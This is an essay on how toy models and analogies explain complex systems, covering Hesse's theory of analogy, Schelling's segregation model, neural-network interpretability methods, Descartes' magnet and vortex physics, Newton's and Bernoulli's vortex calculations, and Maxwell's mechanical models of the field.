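# Toy Models and Analogies as Explanations of Complex Systems, from Descartes' Particles to AI Interpretability

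## What models, analogues and toy models are, and what they can explain

A scientific model is a simplified thing or description that people use to study something else, which philosophers call the model's target. Some models are objects, such as a small wooden car that engineers put in a wind tunnel to learn how air flows round a real one. Others are equations, or situations that exist only in the imagination, such as Niels Bohr's picture of the atom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, scientists learn from a model by first finding out how it behaves and then translating what they found into a claim about the target.

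Translating results from a model to its target is harder than studying the model. Engineers can precisely measure the drag on a 1:100 model of a ship, but they cannot multiply the result by a hundred to get the drag on the ship itself. The relation between the two is complicated and non-linear, and finding it takes a separate study. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when inferences from a model to its target are sound. The question now matters in practice to people who study artificial neural networks, because they also use small systems to explain large ones.

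### Simplified models and real stand-ins

Idealisation is deliberate simplification or distortion. Leaving a pendulum's colour out of a model does no harm and assumes nothing false, but treating the ice as frictionless in a model of skating is a distortion, since real ice has a little friction. Many models both simplify and distort. The textbook model of the planets, for example, ignores everything about a planet except its motion and treats it as a perfect sphere.

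In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) define toy models as highly idealised, extremely simple models that include only a few causal factors but still refer to a real phenomenon, though they admit that the boundary is vague. Their main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation, which represents a city as a grid and its inhabitants as counters of two colours. *Talk about toy models* (Luczak, 2017) argues instead that some toy models serve important purposes without representing any target, using the Kac ring, a very simple model from statistical mechanics, as an example.

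An analogue system is a real system that scientists study in place of the target because they think the two behave in the same way. Engineers who want to know the stresses that twisting would cause in a planned structure can build a system of pipes, run water through it and measure the flow. This works, within limits, because the equations for an ideal fluid and for twisting have the same mathematical form.

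Two systems can obey the same equation while having little else in common, as a pendulum and an electric circuit do. For small swings, the pendulum's angle *x* obeys the equation d²*x*/d*t*² = −ω²*x*, where ω² is the strength of gravity divided by the pendulum's length. The charge in a simple circuit with a coil and a capacitor obeys the same equation, with ω² equal to one over the product of inductance and capacitance, so solving one equation also solves the other. The philosopher Mary Hesse called this a formal analogy, and called a likeness in the properties themselves a material analogy. The limits of a formal analogy can be stated precisely. For wide swings, sin *x* replaces *x* in the pendulum's equation but the circuit's equation stays the same, so we can no longer infer the behavior of one system from the other.

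### Hesse's billiard balls

Most analogies in science have no shared equation to show where they stop holding. Hesse's best-known example, from a classic 1963 text, is physicists' picture of a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. The balls bounce off one another and hit the walls of the container, and these impacts produce the pressure. Hesse sorted the features of the balls into three groups. The positive analogy contains the features that molecules share, such as mass. The negative analogy contains those that molecules lack, such as colour. The neutral analogy contains the features that nobody has yet been able to put in either group.

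Her example of a neutral feature is the cross section, roughly the area that one particle's path must pass through to hit another. Two hard balls of diameter *d* collide whenever their centres would pass within *d* of each other, so the area is π*d*², however fast they move. A physicist who applies this to molecules gets a new prediction about gases, but it is not quite right, because molecules have no hard edge. They attract one another weakly at a distance and repel one another strongly close up, so the effective area changes with their speed. Both the prediction and its error come from the neutral analogy, since the positive analogy contains only what physicists already knew about both systems.

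The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) collects several historical cases of both outcomes. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against spasms when he saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Only morphine had done that before. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, as morphine does, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed it. Nineteenth-century physicists had less success when they thought of atoms as resonant tuning forks. For years they searched the spectral lines of the light that atoms give off for the frequency patterns of a vibrating fork, but quantum theory eventually explained the lines in an entirely different way.

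An argument from analogy needs similarities that are relevant to its conclusion, and having many of them is not enough. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the Sun as the Earth does, that several have moons and that all turn on an axis, and he thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they too have inhabitants. These similarities support his conclusion only if they have something to do with life, and listing them does not show that they do. Hesse called the likenesses between two systems horizontal relations, and the connections among features inside one system vertical relations. In 1769 Joseph Priestley argued from a single similarity, but a vertical relation connected it to his conclusion. There is no gravitational pull inside a hollow shell of uniform density, because gravity weakens with the square of distance. Priestley knew that a hollow charged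 shell likewise has no electrical influence inside it, and he proposed that electrical force also follows an inverse-square law.

Even a good analogy may not count as evidence in the ordinary sense. Hesse held that a material analogy can raise the probability of a hypothesis about the target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on models, the philosopher Paul Bartha disagrees because scientists already know the facts that make up the analogy, so citing them adds no new data. He thinks an analogy can only justify giving a hypothesis a starting probability high enough to take seriously. On either view, Schaumann still had to test his hypothesis on laboratory animals.

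### What people use models for

A model can be good for one purpose and useless for another, and four purposes are easy to confuse.

Teaching is the most familiar use of analogies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that people often reason about electric current as if it were water in a pipe. Teachers use such comparisons to introduce a subject. The comparison works if it helps students begin to think about circuits, and they don't need to believe that a wire is full of liquid.

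Models also suggest hypotheses. In 2000 Drăgulescu and Yakovenko modelled an economy on colliding gas molecules. Their agents have money but no plans or preferences. Two agents meet at random, pool their money and split it at random. If they hold *m*₁ and *m*₂, one leaves with ε(*m*₁ + *m*₂) and the other with the rest, where ε is a random number between 0 and 1. With 30 and 70 units and ε = 0.2, they leave with 20 and 80. The total stays the same, as energy does when molecules collide. As Reutlinger and colleagues recount, this crude rule reproduces important features of the income distribution in many real economies. It also prompted a successor model in which agents save part of their money at each meeting, which fits the income data better.

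Unlike an explanation, a prediction only has to give the right numbers, which an oracle could do without giving any reasons. With enough computing power, modellers can come close to this by adding poorly understood mechanisms and adjustable parameters until the output matches the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on models warns that this may improve the fit without improving understanding of the mechanism. Toy models can aid understanding but mostly predict badly.

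To explain a phenomenon is to give the reason it occurs. Most theories of explanation require that reason to be true, or approximately true. This is a problem for toy models, because their makers know they are false. Philosophers have several rival accounts of how a false model can still explain.

### How-possibly and how-actually

A how-possibly explanation describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon. A how-actually explanation describes the mechanism that does produce it.

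Schelling's model shows the difference. He scattered agents of two colours at random over a grid with some empty squares. An agent moves to a nearby empty square if fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the agents have sorted themselves into blocks of one colour, although they would have been content in a mixed city and would even have preferred one. Many people had thought that segregation on this scale must come from strong racial hostility. The model shows that it could arise without such hostility. Its lack of realism hardly matters for this purpose, because one clear possibility is enough to refute a claim of necessity.

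Running Schelling's model cannot show whether mild preferences were the main cause of segregation in Chicago or mattered very little compared with money and policy. In the model, every agent knows the colour of all its neighbours and can move at any time. Income and education make no difference, and the city starts from a random mixture, which no real city did. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the model gives a how-possibly explanation, and they say the same of the model of colliding traders.

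Reutlinger and colleagues contrast both with a model of the Sun and a single planet. This is also a toy model, since it leaves out every other body in the solar system, but it belongs to Newtonian mechanics, a theory with a great deal of independent support. Astronomers can use the theory to add the other planets back, and when they do, the orbit shifts a little from the simple ellipse. They therefore know roughly how wrong the model is, and can accept it as an approximately true account of why the planet moves as it does. Reutlinger and colleagues call such models embedded. They call Schelling's model autonomous, because no established theory of cities can be used to work out how the result changes when income and housing policy are added back. They claim that some autonomous toy models, though not necessarily all, give only how-possibly explanations, and that a general philosophy of idealisation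 will not show that every such model does more.

People who follow Schelling's model often have a strong sense that they now see why cities segregate, but that sense is poor evidence that they do. On the account that Reutlinger and colleagues defend, a scientist who grasps a model understands how a phenomenon actually arises if the model explains that, and how it might possibly arise if the model explains only that much. Grasping is the same in both cases. It may consist in picturing the moves on the grid or seeing what would follow from a change in the rule, and a person can do either even if the model is wrong about Chicago. Astrology is intelligible too, as the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks point out, and it fails as a theory for other reasons.

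The feeling of insight may even lead researchers towards the less realistic model. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds in the Stockholm area between 1993 and 1997. It has 87,924 agents, whose ages, marital status and work histories come from demographic data. It is much closer to its target than Schelling's grid is to any city, but Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can hold it in mind, so a researcher who went by the sense of insight would prefer the grid.

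### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which, unlike the weights, varies with the network's input. Language models are large networks whose inputs and outputs are pieces of text.

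Training sets the network's weights. A computer compares the network's output with the desired output, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. Engineers therefore get a system that performs a task without designing how it does so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note how odd it is that researchers know every weight exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not know how the network solves its problem. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless, on its own, as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context.

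Interpretability researchers look for a more useful level of description. Many work with features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and take each feature to be a direction in the space of activations. Suppose a layer has two units and French text pushes their activations along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the results gives a score for how French the input is. Activations of (6, 8) score 10 and activations of (4, −3) score 0, although the first unit is fairly active in both cases, because the feature depends on both units together. A network may also represent more features than it has units, with directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists must posit and then look for, but they do not commit to the view that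 all features are directions. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform a task, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

Researchers use ablation to test whether part of a neural network matters: they remove the part and see what changes. They usually do this by setting its activations to zero or to their average value and running the network again. Biologists do something similar when they knock out a gene. Both methods rely on the idea that one thing causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second.

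Finding information inside a network is weaker evidence. Researchers can train a second, small program, called a probe, to read a property of a sentence from the network's activations, but the probe may succeed even if the network does not use that property. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

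Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a distinction similar to the one between how-possibly and how-actually explanations. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's own. Two programs can sort any list into the same order, one by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item and the other by swapping neighbours that are out of order. Someone who sees only the sorted lists cannot tell which program produced them. Similarly, an explanation that matches only a network's outputs shows at best how the network might work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the search for a better explanation depends on the conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn. They think the project is hopeless if that conjecture is false.

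Because large networks are so hard to take apart, researchers often train networks small enough to study completely and propose that a language model works in the same way. The positive analogy is that both are networks produced by similar training. They differ in size, in data and in how many things go on inside them at once. Whether they share a mechanism belongs to the neutral analogy, and further study of the tiny network alone will not settle it. Drawing conclusions about a complicated system from a simple one needs a justification. For the pendulum and the circuit it was a shared equation, and for the single planet it was a tested theory of what the missing bodies would add. Nobody yet has a comparable theory for the mechanisms inside a language model. Researchers can, however, change one part of a language model, hold the rest fixed and run it again, which Schelling could never do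 with Chicago.

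## Historical cases: Descartes' particles and the test of his vortices

René Descartes (1596–1650) is best known as a philosopher of mind and knowledge, but he spent much of his life on physics. In his *Principles of Philosophy* of 1644 he tried to explain the visible world, from tides and volcanoes to glass and gunpowder, by the size, shape and motion of particles too small to see. He thought it much better to take what happens in large bodies as a model for tiny ones than to invent strange entities harder to understand than the things they are supposed to explain. In Hesse's terms this is a material analogy. Descartes felt sure that tiny bodies have some size and shape, but their particular shapes belonged to the neutral analogy.

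Descartes was arguing against the university philosophers who explained a body's behaviour by its "substantial form", an essence that gave the body its powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Physics* recounts that he had once thought of heaviness this way himself, and later complained that it treated a falling stone as if it knew where the centre of the Earth was. Magnets were a hard case for him. William Gilbert's *De Magnete* (1600) had reported a series of experiments that, as the historian John Schuster explains, a reader could take as evidence of an immaterial power with some of the abilities of a soul. Descartes accepted the experiments but tried to explain them by the motion of particles instead.

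### The magnet

Descartes held that space is completely full, so the finest matter has to squeeze between small round globules. Where three globules touch, they leave a gap with three curved sides. A piece of matter that passes through the gap comes out with three grooves, which wind round it like the thread of a screw because it twists as it travels. The grooves on particles that reach the Earth from the southern sky wind in the opposite direction to those on particles from the northern sky.

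In Descartes' model, the interior of the Earth has narrow channels parallel to its axis, threaded to match the particles that pass through them. A channel that fits southern particles will not fit northern ones, just as a left-handed nut will not go onto a right-handed bolt. The French edition of 1647, reprinted in the *Oeuvres de Descartes*, also explains why particles move through each channel in only one direction. Very fine hairs line the channel, lying flat when a particle enters from the usual end but bristling up to block any particle that tries to enter from the other. A southern particle therefore crosses the Earth from south to north and cannot go back the way it came, so it returns through the air to the southern half and goes in again. The northern particles make the same circuit in reverse.

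Air and water have no such channels, because their parts are too small and never keep still. Iron is the only metal that has them. In a lodestone, a natural magnet, the channels have kept one position for a long time and their hairs have stiffened. In ordinary iron, the channels point in all directions, and the hairs have bent back and forth so often that they flip easily. This is why iron readily becomes magnetic near a lodestone.

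Descartes used these parts to explain the behaviour of magnets one effect at a time. If a magnet lies at an angle to the stream of particles, they push against the walls of its channels until the channels line up with the stream, so the magnet turns to point north and south. If someone saws a magnet in two across its length, particles that leave one half at the cut can enter the other, so the two new faces are opposite poles.

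Descartes explains magnetic attraction as a push from the surrounding air, without any pull. Particles move faster inside a magnet than in air, and when they leave it they travel straight for a short distance before the air turns them aside. If the opposite pole of a second magnet is close enough, they enter its channels instead of turning, and they drive out the air between the two magnets. Because no space is empty, the displaced air has to go somewhere, so it moves behind the magnets and pushes them together.

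When like poles face each other, the particles that leave one magnet cannot enter the other. The channels with the right thread are exits, whose hairs block particles from entering, and the other channels have the wrong thread. The particles need room to escape sideways, so they force the magnets apart. Descartes describes a magnet fixed upright in a little boat on water. When someone brings the same pole of another magnet towards it, the boat moves away before the two can touch.

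### Thirty-four properties and no numbers

Descartes listed 34 properties of magnets, most of them from Gilbert, and explained each with his particles. Besides the familiar attraction of iron, the list includes some curious effects. An iron top that hangs spinning from a magnet keeps spinning freely. An iron plate laid against a pole weakens the magnet's pull on other iron, while a plate of any other material makes no difference. A magnet loses its strength in a fire. Descartes claimed that his particles explained all this so easily that people would be persuaded they exist even if he had not derived them from first principles.

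Two opposite threads and one-way channels together account for turning, attraction, repulsion and the new poles of a cut magnet, which is much more impressive than a separate story for each. But Descartes knew these properties before he designed the particles, and he added parts as he needed them. For instance, he explained the difference between lodestone and iron by how stiff the hairs are, which nobody could check. He even explained a property that he wasn't sure existed. Some people said that a compass needle's deviation from true north vanishes when the magnet stands upright on one pole, and Descartes wrote that it vanishes or perhaps is only smaller. His mechanism could account for either result, so seeing the deviation vanish would not have supported it.

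Descartes' articles on turning, dip, attraction and repulsion contain no numerical predictions, such as how strongly two magnets attract or how quickly the attraction weakens with distance. When James Clerk Maxwell pictured magnetism as whirling matter two centuries later, he gave equations for his vortices. Descartes comes closest to a numerical prediction when he describes dip, the angle at which a magnetised needle tilts towards the ground. He says the needle lies level at the equator, stands upright at the pole, and in between points roughly towards the middle of the stretch of inner Earth between the needle and the pole.

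We can try to turn that into an angle. At latitude 45°, the middle of the stretch is 22.5° further north. A line from the needle to that point slopes down at about 26° if the inner Earth begins a tenth of the way down to the centre, and at about 70° if it begins halfway down. Since these articles do not fix the depth, almost any measured dip would have fit the theory. They do predict more dip nearer the pole, which is correct, but Gilbert had already said so.

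The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens favored mechanical explanations but doubted Descartes' screw-like particles. He agreed that a magnetic matter flows right through the Earth, and he offered the dip of needles in different climates as evidence. But in a text printed in his *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XIX*, he found it strange that Descartes had dared to send grooved particles all that way, turning through threads that fit them exactly.

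### A stick, a ball and some eels

Descartes had worked in the same style seven years earlier, in the *Dioptrics* and the *Meteors* of 1637. The *Meteors* describes water as long, smooth, slippery particles, like little eels, that slide over one another and never tangle for long. The comparison makes wetness easy to imagine but, like the screws, provides nothing to measure.

The *Dioptrics* compares light to what a blind man feels through his stick. A stone at one end moves his hand at the other at once, though nothing travels up the stick. On this view, light is a pressure that crosses the air instantly. To explain why light bends when it enters water, Descartes switched to a tennis ball breaking through a thin linen sheet. The sheet slows the ball's downward motion but leaves its sideways motion unchanged, so the ball changes direction.

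This comparison does lead to a formula. Let the ball travel at speed *v*₁ before the surface and *v*₂ after it, and let *i* and *r* be the angles between its path and a line perpendicular to the surface. The sideways speed stays the same, so *v*₁ sin *i* = *v*₂ sin *r*, and sin *i* / sin *r* always equals *v*₂/*v*₁. The ratio of sines is also constant for light, and physicists still use this law. But light that enters water at 45° continues at about 32°, closer to the perpendicular, whereas a ball that slows down bends away from it. To bend like light, the ball would have to speed up by a third at the surface, so Descartes supposed that a racket hit it again there. This mechanism required light to travel faster in water than in air, but in 1850 Léon Foucault measured its speed in water and found it lower. The mechanism also conflicted with Descartes' comparison of light to a stick, because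 light that arrives in an instant cannot travel faster in one substance than in another.

### Two clocks and a code

At the end of the *Principles*, Descartes imagined a reader asking how he could know the shapes of invisible particles. He answered that he had worked like someone who understands machinery and can guess the design of a machine's hidden parts from the visible ones. He had asked what effects tiny bodies of various shapes would produce, then found those effects in nature and could think of no other explanation for them.

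Descartes conceded that God could have produced everything we see in many different ways, just as a craftsman can make two clocks that keep equally good time and look the same from outside but have quite different works inside. He said he would be satisfied if what he had written agreed with the phenomena, because medicine and engineering need no more than that. In today's terms, he was claiming only a how-possibly explanation.

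In the next article, Descartes partly retracts this, saying that his explanations have moral certainty, which means enough certainty for the conduct of life. He gives the example of people who have never been to Rome but are sure that it is a town in Italy, although everyone who told them so might have been lying. He also imagines someone who reads a message in cipher by guessing that each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet, and gets good Latin sentences. The writer might have meant something else, but nobody would believe it. Descartes thought that anyone who saw how much about magnets, fire and the heavens followed from his few principles should find it just as hard to believe that those principles were false.

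The cipher comparison suits Descartes' general principles better than his particles. A cipher of that kind has fewer than thirty possible keys, and the reader has to apply the same key to every letter, so a page of sensible Latin is very unlikely to come from luck. Descartes' general principles, that everything happens by size, shape and motion, were fixed in this way. But he could choose the particles' shape, the thread of the channels, the stiffness of the hairs and the resistance of the air, and he could keep making such choices as he moved down the list of properties. That freedom is like letting the reader change the key at every word, which would make it possible to get sensible Latin from any page.

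Scholars disagree about what Descartes meant to claim. Daniel Garber thinks that by the time of the *Principles* Descartes had given up on knowing the hidden mechanisms and valued his conjectures only as reliable guides to future experience. Finnur Dellsén, in *Certainty and Explanation in Descartes' Philosophy of Science*, finds no independent evidence for such a change of mind. He argues that a Cartesian explanation never had to be true. Its purpose was to support the general thesis that matter with nothing but extension in space can account for everything in nature, and a possible mechanism is enough for that. He finds nothing in the laws of motion or the phenomena that settles, for example, whether the particles are shaped like screws or spikes.

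Manuel Barrantes, in *Cartesian Certainty, Realism and Scientific Inference*, reads Descartes as something close to a modern scientific realist. On this reading, Descartes' clock analogy means only that his explanations lack absolute certainty, which he reserved for a few things such as the existence of God. They could be wrong, just as our eyes could deceive us, but this is unlikely. Barrantes quotes a letter in which Descartes says it is easy to fit a different cause to each of many effects, but not so easy to fit one cause to all of them unless it is the true one.

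The text gives some support to each side. Part IV of the *Principles* opens with Descartes saying that his story of how the world formed is false, since God made the world complete, but that he will keep it because it leads to the true natures of things as they are now. Someone who cared only about possible mechanisms would hardly need to make that distinction, or to bring in the cipher. Dellsén seems to be right about the strength of the evidence, though, whatever Descartes believed. Barrantes' summary of the magnet theory accidentally illustrates this. In the summary, the screws hook together into strings that pull the magnets towards each other, while in the *Principles* displaced air pushes them. Both mechanisms use screw-shaped particles, and they produce the same effect in different ways.

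### Collisions in a crowded world

Descartes also gave seven rules for what happens when two bodies collide, and these do make definite predictions. He believed that collisions preserve the total "quantity of motion", which is the sum of each body's size multiplied by its speed. If a body of size 3 and speed 5 collides with a body of size 2 and speed 4, the total is 23 before and after. Direction doesn't affect the total, so a body that bounces straight back at the same speed keeps the same quantity of motion.

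Descartes' fourth rule of collision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that a smaller body can never move a larger one at rest, however fast it comes. Throwing a stone at a heavier one hanging from a string shows that this is wrong. The rule also contradicts the fifth, which covers a larger body that hits a smaller one at rest. Suppose a body of size 3 moves at speed 4 and hits a body of size 1 at rest. According to the fifth rule, they go on together at speed 3, which keeps the total of size times speed at 12. To an observer moving alongside the large body at its original speed, the small body appears to come in at speed 4 and hit a large one at rest, so by the fourth rule it should bounce off. But two observers cannot disagree about whether the bodies separate. Descartes could avoid the contradiction only by insisting that rest and motion are really different states,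 so that one observer is mistaken about which body is moving.

Descartes answered the objection that experience contradicts his rules by saying that they apply to two perfectly hard bodies cut off from everything around them. Real bodies always touch many others, which help or hinder their motion. A stone at rest in air, for example, is surrounded by countless fluid particles moving in every direction, so a small push may be enough to upset the balance among them and set the stone moving. The French edition adds that the proofs of the rules are so certain that we should trust our reason over our senses, even if experience seemed to show the contrary.

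Surrounding matter does disturb collisions, and a law can reasonably describe ideal conditions, but in Descartes' physics those conditions can never occur. There is no empty space, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a body can move only if a whole ring of bodies moves with it. Two bodies therefore never meet alone. Descartes also had no way to calculate what the surrounding matter would do. He could attribute any difference between an experiment and his rule to the surroundings, so no result could count against the rule.

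Appealing to other bodies is reasonable when someone can calculate their effect beforehand. In the 1840s Uranus was deviating from its predicted path, and astronomers who trusted Newton's theory blamed an unknown planet. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where that planet had to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. He would have been wrong if they had found nothing there, whereas Descartes made no comparable prediction when he appealed to the surrounding fluid.

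### Newton's test of the vortices

The most influential part of Descartes' physics was his account of the planets. He supposed that a vortex, an enormous whirlpool of fine matter, surrounds the Sun and carries the planets round it. Each planet sits in the band where its tendency to fly outwards balances that of the matter around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as highly intuitive, and it explained why all the planets go round the Sun in the same direction. It also gave Descartes a way to avoid the Church's censure. He defined motion as a change of neighbours, and the Earth stays among the same matter in its band, so he could say that it goes round the Sun without, strictly speaking, moving.

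The vortex, unlike the screws inside a magnet, had to match numbers astronomers already had. Johannes Kepler had found in 1619 that a planet's period, the time it takes to go round the Sun, grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the Sun. Saturn is 9.54 times as far from the Sun as the Earth, and 9.54 to the power 3/2 is 29.5, which is Saturn's period in years. Isaac Newton asked in Book II of the *Principia* (1687) what periods a vortex would produce.

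Newton pictured a uniform fluid as a nest of thin shells round a spinning globe. The globe drags the innermost shell round, that shell drags the next, and so on outwards. He assumed that the friction between neighbouring shells is proportional to their area of contact and to the speed at which they slide past each other. Once the motion is steady, the shell inside must drag each shell forward exactly as much as the shell outside holds it back, so the friction must be the same at every distance. If *r* is the distance from the centre and ω is the rate of turning, the area grows as *r*² and the sliding speed is proportional to *r* × dω/d*r*. Their product, *r*³ × dω/d*r*, must be constant, so ω falls as 1/*r*² and the period grows as *r*². By this rule, Saturn would take about 91 years to go round the Sun.

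Newton mistakenly balanced the forces on a turning shell instead of their turning effects, which are the forces multiplied by their distance from the axis. Johann Bernoulli pointed this out in 1730, as did George Stokes in 1845. The correction adds one more factor of *r*, so that *r*⁴ × dω/d*r* is constant, ω falls as 1/*r*³ and the period grows as the cube of the distance. Saturn's year then comes to about 868 Earth years. The corrected vortex fits the planets much worse than Newton's version did, so his error did not hurt the Cartesians' case.

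Newton's second argument does not depend on friction. The orbits of Venus and Mars are not centred on the same point, so the gap between them is wider on one side of the Sun than on the other. A fluid circulating in this gap has to speed up where the gap is narrow, as a river does. It should therefore carry the Earth faster there, but the Earth moves more slowly.

### The defenders' replies

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who rejected attraction across empty space as firmly as Descartes would have, published his own vortex theory in 1689. In his "harmonic" vortex, the fluid's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. This reproduces another of Kepler's laws, that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. But if the whole vortex moves this way, a planet's period, which is proportional to distance divided by speed, grows as *r*², and Saturn again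 takes 91 years to orbit the Sun.

Leibniz therefore needed one rule for the fluid within the range of a single planet's orbit and another for the fluid between planets. For the second rule, he suggested that every ring of the vortex contains the same amount of living force, his term for matter multiplied by the square of its speed. The matter in a ring grows as *r*, so the square of the speed must fall as 1/*r*, which gives the 3/2 power. He had no independent reason to think the rings share living force equally, and he did not explain how neighbouring bands could follow both rules without friction removing the difference.

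Bernoulli's reply, which won the prize of the Paris Academy of Sciences in 1730, was mathematically stronger. He corrected Newton's balance of forces and assumed that friction also increases with the fluid's pressure, which the whirling produces. He found that periods grow as the 4/3 power of distance in a cylindrical vortex and as the 5/3 power in a spherical one. Kepler's third law requires the 3/2 power, exactly halfway between them. To get this from a spherical vortex, Bernoulli assumed that the fluid's density falls as one over the square root of the distance.

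| Vortex | Period grows as | Saturn's period in years |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's sphere | *r*² | 91 |
| Newton's sphere, corrected | *r*³ | 868 |
| Leibniz's harmonic vortex, if it covers all the planets | *r*² | 91 |
| Bernoulli's cylinder | *r*^(4/3) | 20 |
| Bernoulli's sphere, uniform density | *r*^(5/3) | 43 |
| Observed | *r*^(3/2) | 29.5 |

Bernoulli's reply shows that Newton had refuted only vortices in a uniform fluid with a particular law of friction, and a defender could change either assumption. But nobody could measure the fluid's density, and Bernoulli chose it to produce the answer he already knew. Jupiter's moons also obey the 3/2 power, so the smaller vortex around Jupiter would need its density to vary in the same way. Newton's inverse-square attraction gives the 3/2 power for both planets and moons without any such adjustment.

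Newton offered no mechanism for that attraction, and many Cartesians regarded it as the kind of occult quality that Descartes had removed from physics. They preferred a theory they could picture, and the vortex theory still had supporters until about the middle of the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two main reasons why it failed. No Cartesian produced a mathematical treatment that matched the accuracy and range of Newton's theory, which kept improving. And when Cartesians tested Descartes' ideas about whirling particles, for example by spinning large barrels filled with small particles, the results did not agree with the *Principles*.

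Comets were a further problem for the vortex theory, because they cross the planets' paths at all angles, and some, including Halley's comet, travel round the Sun in the opposite direction, against the supposed current. Alexis Clairaut used Newton's theory to calculate how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay the return of Halley's comet, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in the middle of April 1759. It did so on 13 March, about a month earlier than he predicted.

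## Historical cases: Maxwell's vortices and the dispute over mechanical models

About a hundred years after astronomers gave up Descartes' vortices, the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell (1831–1879) proposed a model of magnetism in which vortices fill space. His vortices do not exist either, but they led him to the equations that physicists still use for electricity, magnetism and light.

### An imaginary fluid

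Maxwell's first paper on electricity, "On Faraday's Lines of Force" (1855–56), used a more modest analogy. Michael Faraday had pictured the space around a magnet as full of lines of force, the curves that iron filings follow, which are closer together where the force is stronger. Faraday could not express this picture mathematically, but Maxwell did so by borrowing the equations of an incompressible fluid, which keeps the same volume under any pressure.

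The fluid's velocity stands for the strength and direction of the field. The same volume must pass every point along a tube each second, so the fluid slows down where the tube widens, just as a field weakens where its lines spread out. Suppose a small source emits a volume *Q* of fluid every second in all directions. At distance *r* the fluid crosses a sphere of area 4π*r*², so its speed is *Q*/(4π*r*²). Doubling the distance divides the speed by four, so the speed follows the same inverse-square law as the force around an electric charge.

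Maxwell hoped to gain precision by referring everything to "the purely geometrical idea of the motion of an imaginary fluid", in a passage quoted in *Maxwell's Early Unitary View of Electricity and Fluid Mechanics*. This is a formal analogy in Hesse's sense, and he made no claim about what electricity is. Some historians think he intended more than a formal analogy. Heimann (1970), in *Maxwell and the modes of consistent representation*, argues that Maxwell adopted two very different physical models in turn, both built on Faraday's concepts, and that the first already appears in the paper on the imaginary fluid.

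Maxwell used the fluid analogy to organise laws that physicists already had. According to *'…a paper …I hold to be great guns'* (Longair, 2015), after the 1856 paper Maxwell had an incomplete set of field equations and no mechanical account of why currents and magnets affect each other.

### Spinning cells and idle wheels

In 1845 Faraday sent polarised light, which vibrates in a single plane, through heavy glass along the lines of magnetic force, and found that the magnetism rotated the plane. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, concluded in 1856 that something in a magnetic field must really be rotating. Maxwell took up this idea in "On Physical Lines of Force" (1861–62), where he modelled all space as filled with elastic cells that spin about the lines of force.

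A spinning cell bulges at its equator and shortens along its axis, as the Earth does slightly. A row of such cells therefore pulls along its length and pushes sideways. Faraday's lines of force seem to do the same, since they draw opposite poles together and spread apart.

In Maxwell's model, neighbouring cells that spin in the same direction have touching surfaces that move in opposite directions, so they would grind against each other. Maxwell separated them with layers of small round particles, as an engineer puts an idle wheel between two gears that have to turn the same way. *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era* (2019) contrasts this with the work of Hermann von Helmholtz, who studied vortices in fluids and accepted jumps in velocity from one vortex to the next. Such jumps were a problem for Maxwell because he was imagining solid machinery.

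The idle wheels prevented friction, and Maxwell also identified their flow with electric current. A wheel turns on the spot if the cells on both sides spin equally fast. If the cells' surfaces move at speeds of 5 and 3, the wheel's centre moves along at half the difference, which is 1. A current therefore occurs where neighbouring cells spin at different speeds. This reproduces the known law connecting a current to the magnetic field around it.

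The model also explains why a current in one wire can start a current in another. When the first current begins, its wheels set the nearest cells spinning, and the spin spreads outwards from cell to cell. It reaches the cells on the near side of the second wire first, so the wheels in that wire run backwards until the cells on the far side are spinning as fast. Faraday had observed such brief currents in 1831, when his galvanometer needle moved only as he switched the current in the other coil on or off.

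Maxwell did not believe equally in every part of his model. He called the rolling contact between wheels and cells awkward, and said he did not propose it as a connection that exists in nature. He took the spinning of the vortices more seriously. On 19 October 1861 he wrote to Faraday about an instrument he had ordered to look for the vortices with a revolving electromagnet. The Earth's magnetism had so far hidden any effect.

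### A wave at the speed of light

Maxwell's most important step was to ask what happens in an insulator. In a metal the wheels can travel from cell to cell, but in glass, air or empty space they cannot. An electric force can only shift them slightly, which distorts the elastic cells, and the cells push back. While the force is changing, the wheels move, and in the model their movement is a current. Maxwell therefore added a term for this "displacement current" to the law for the magnetic field around a current.

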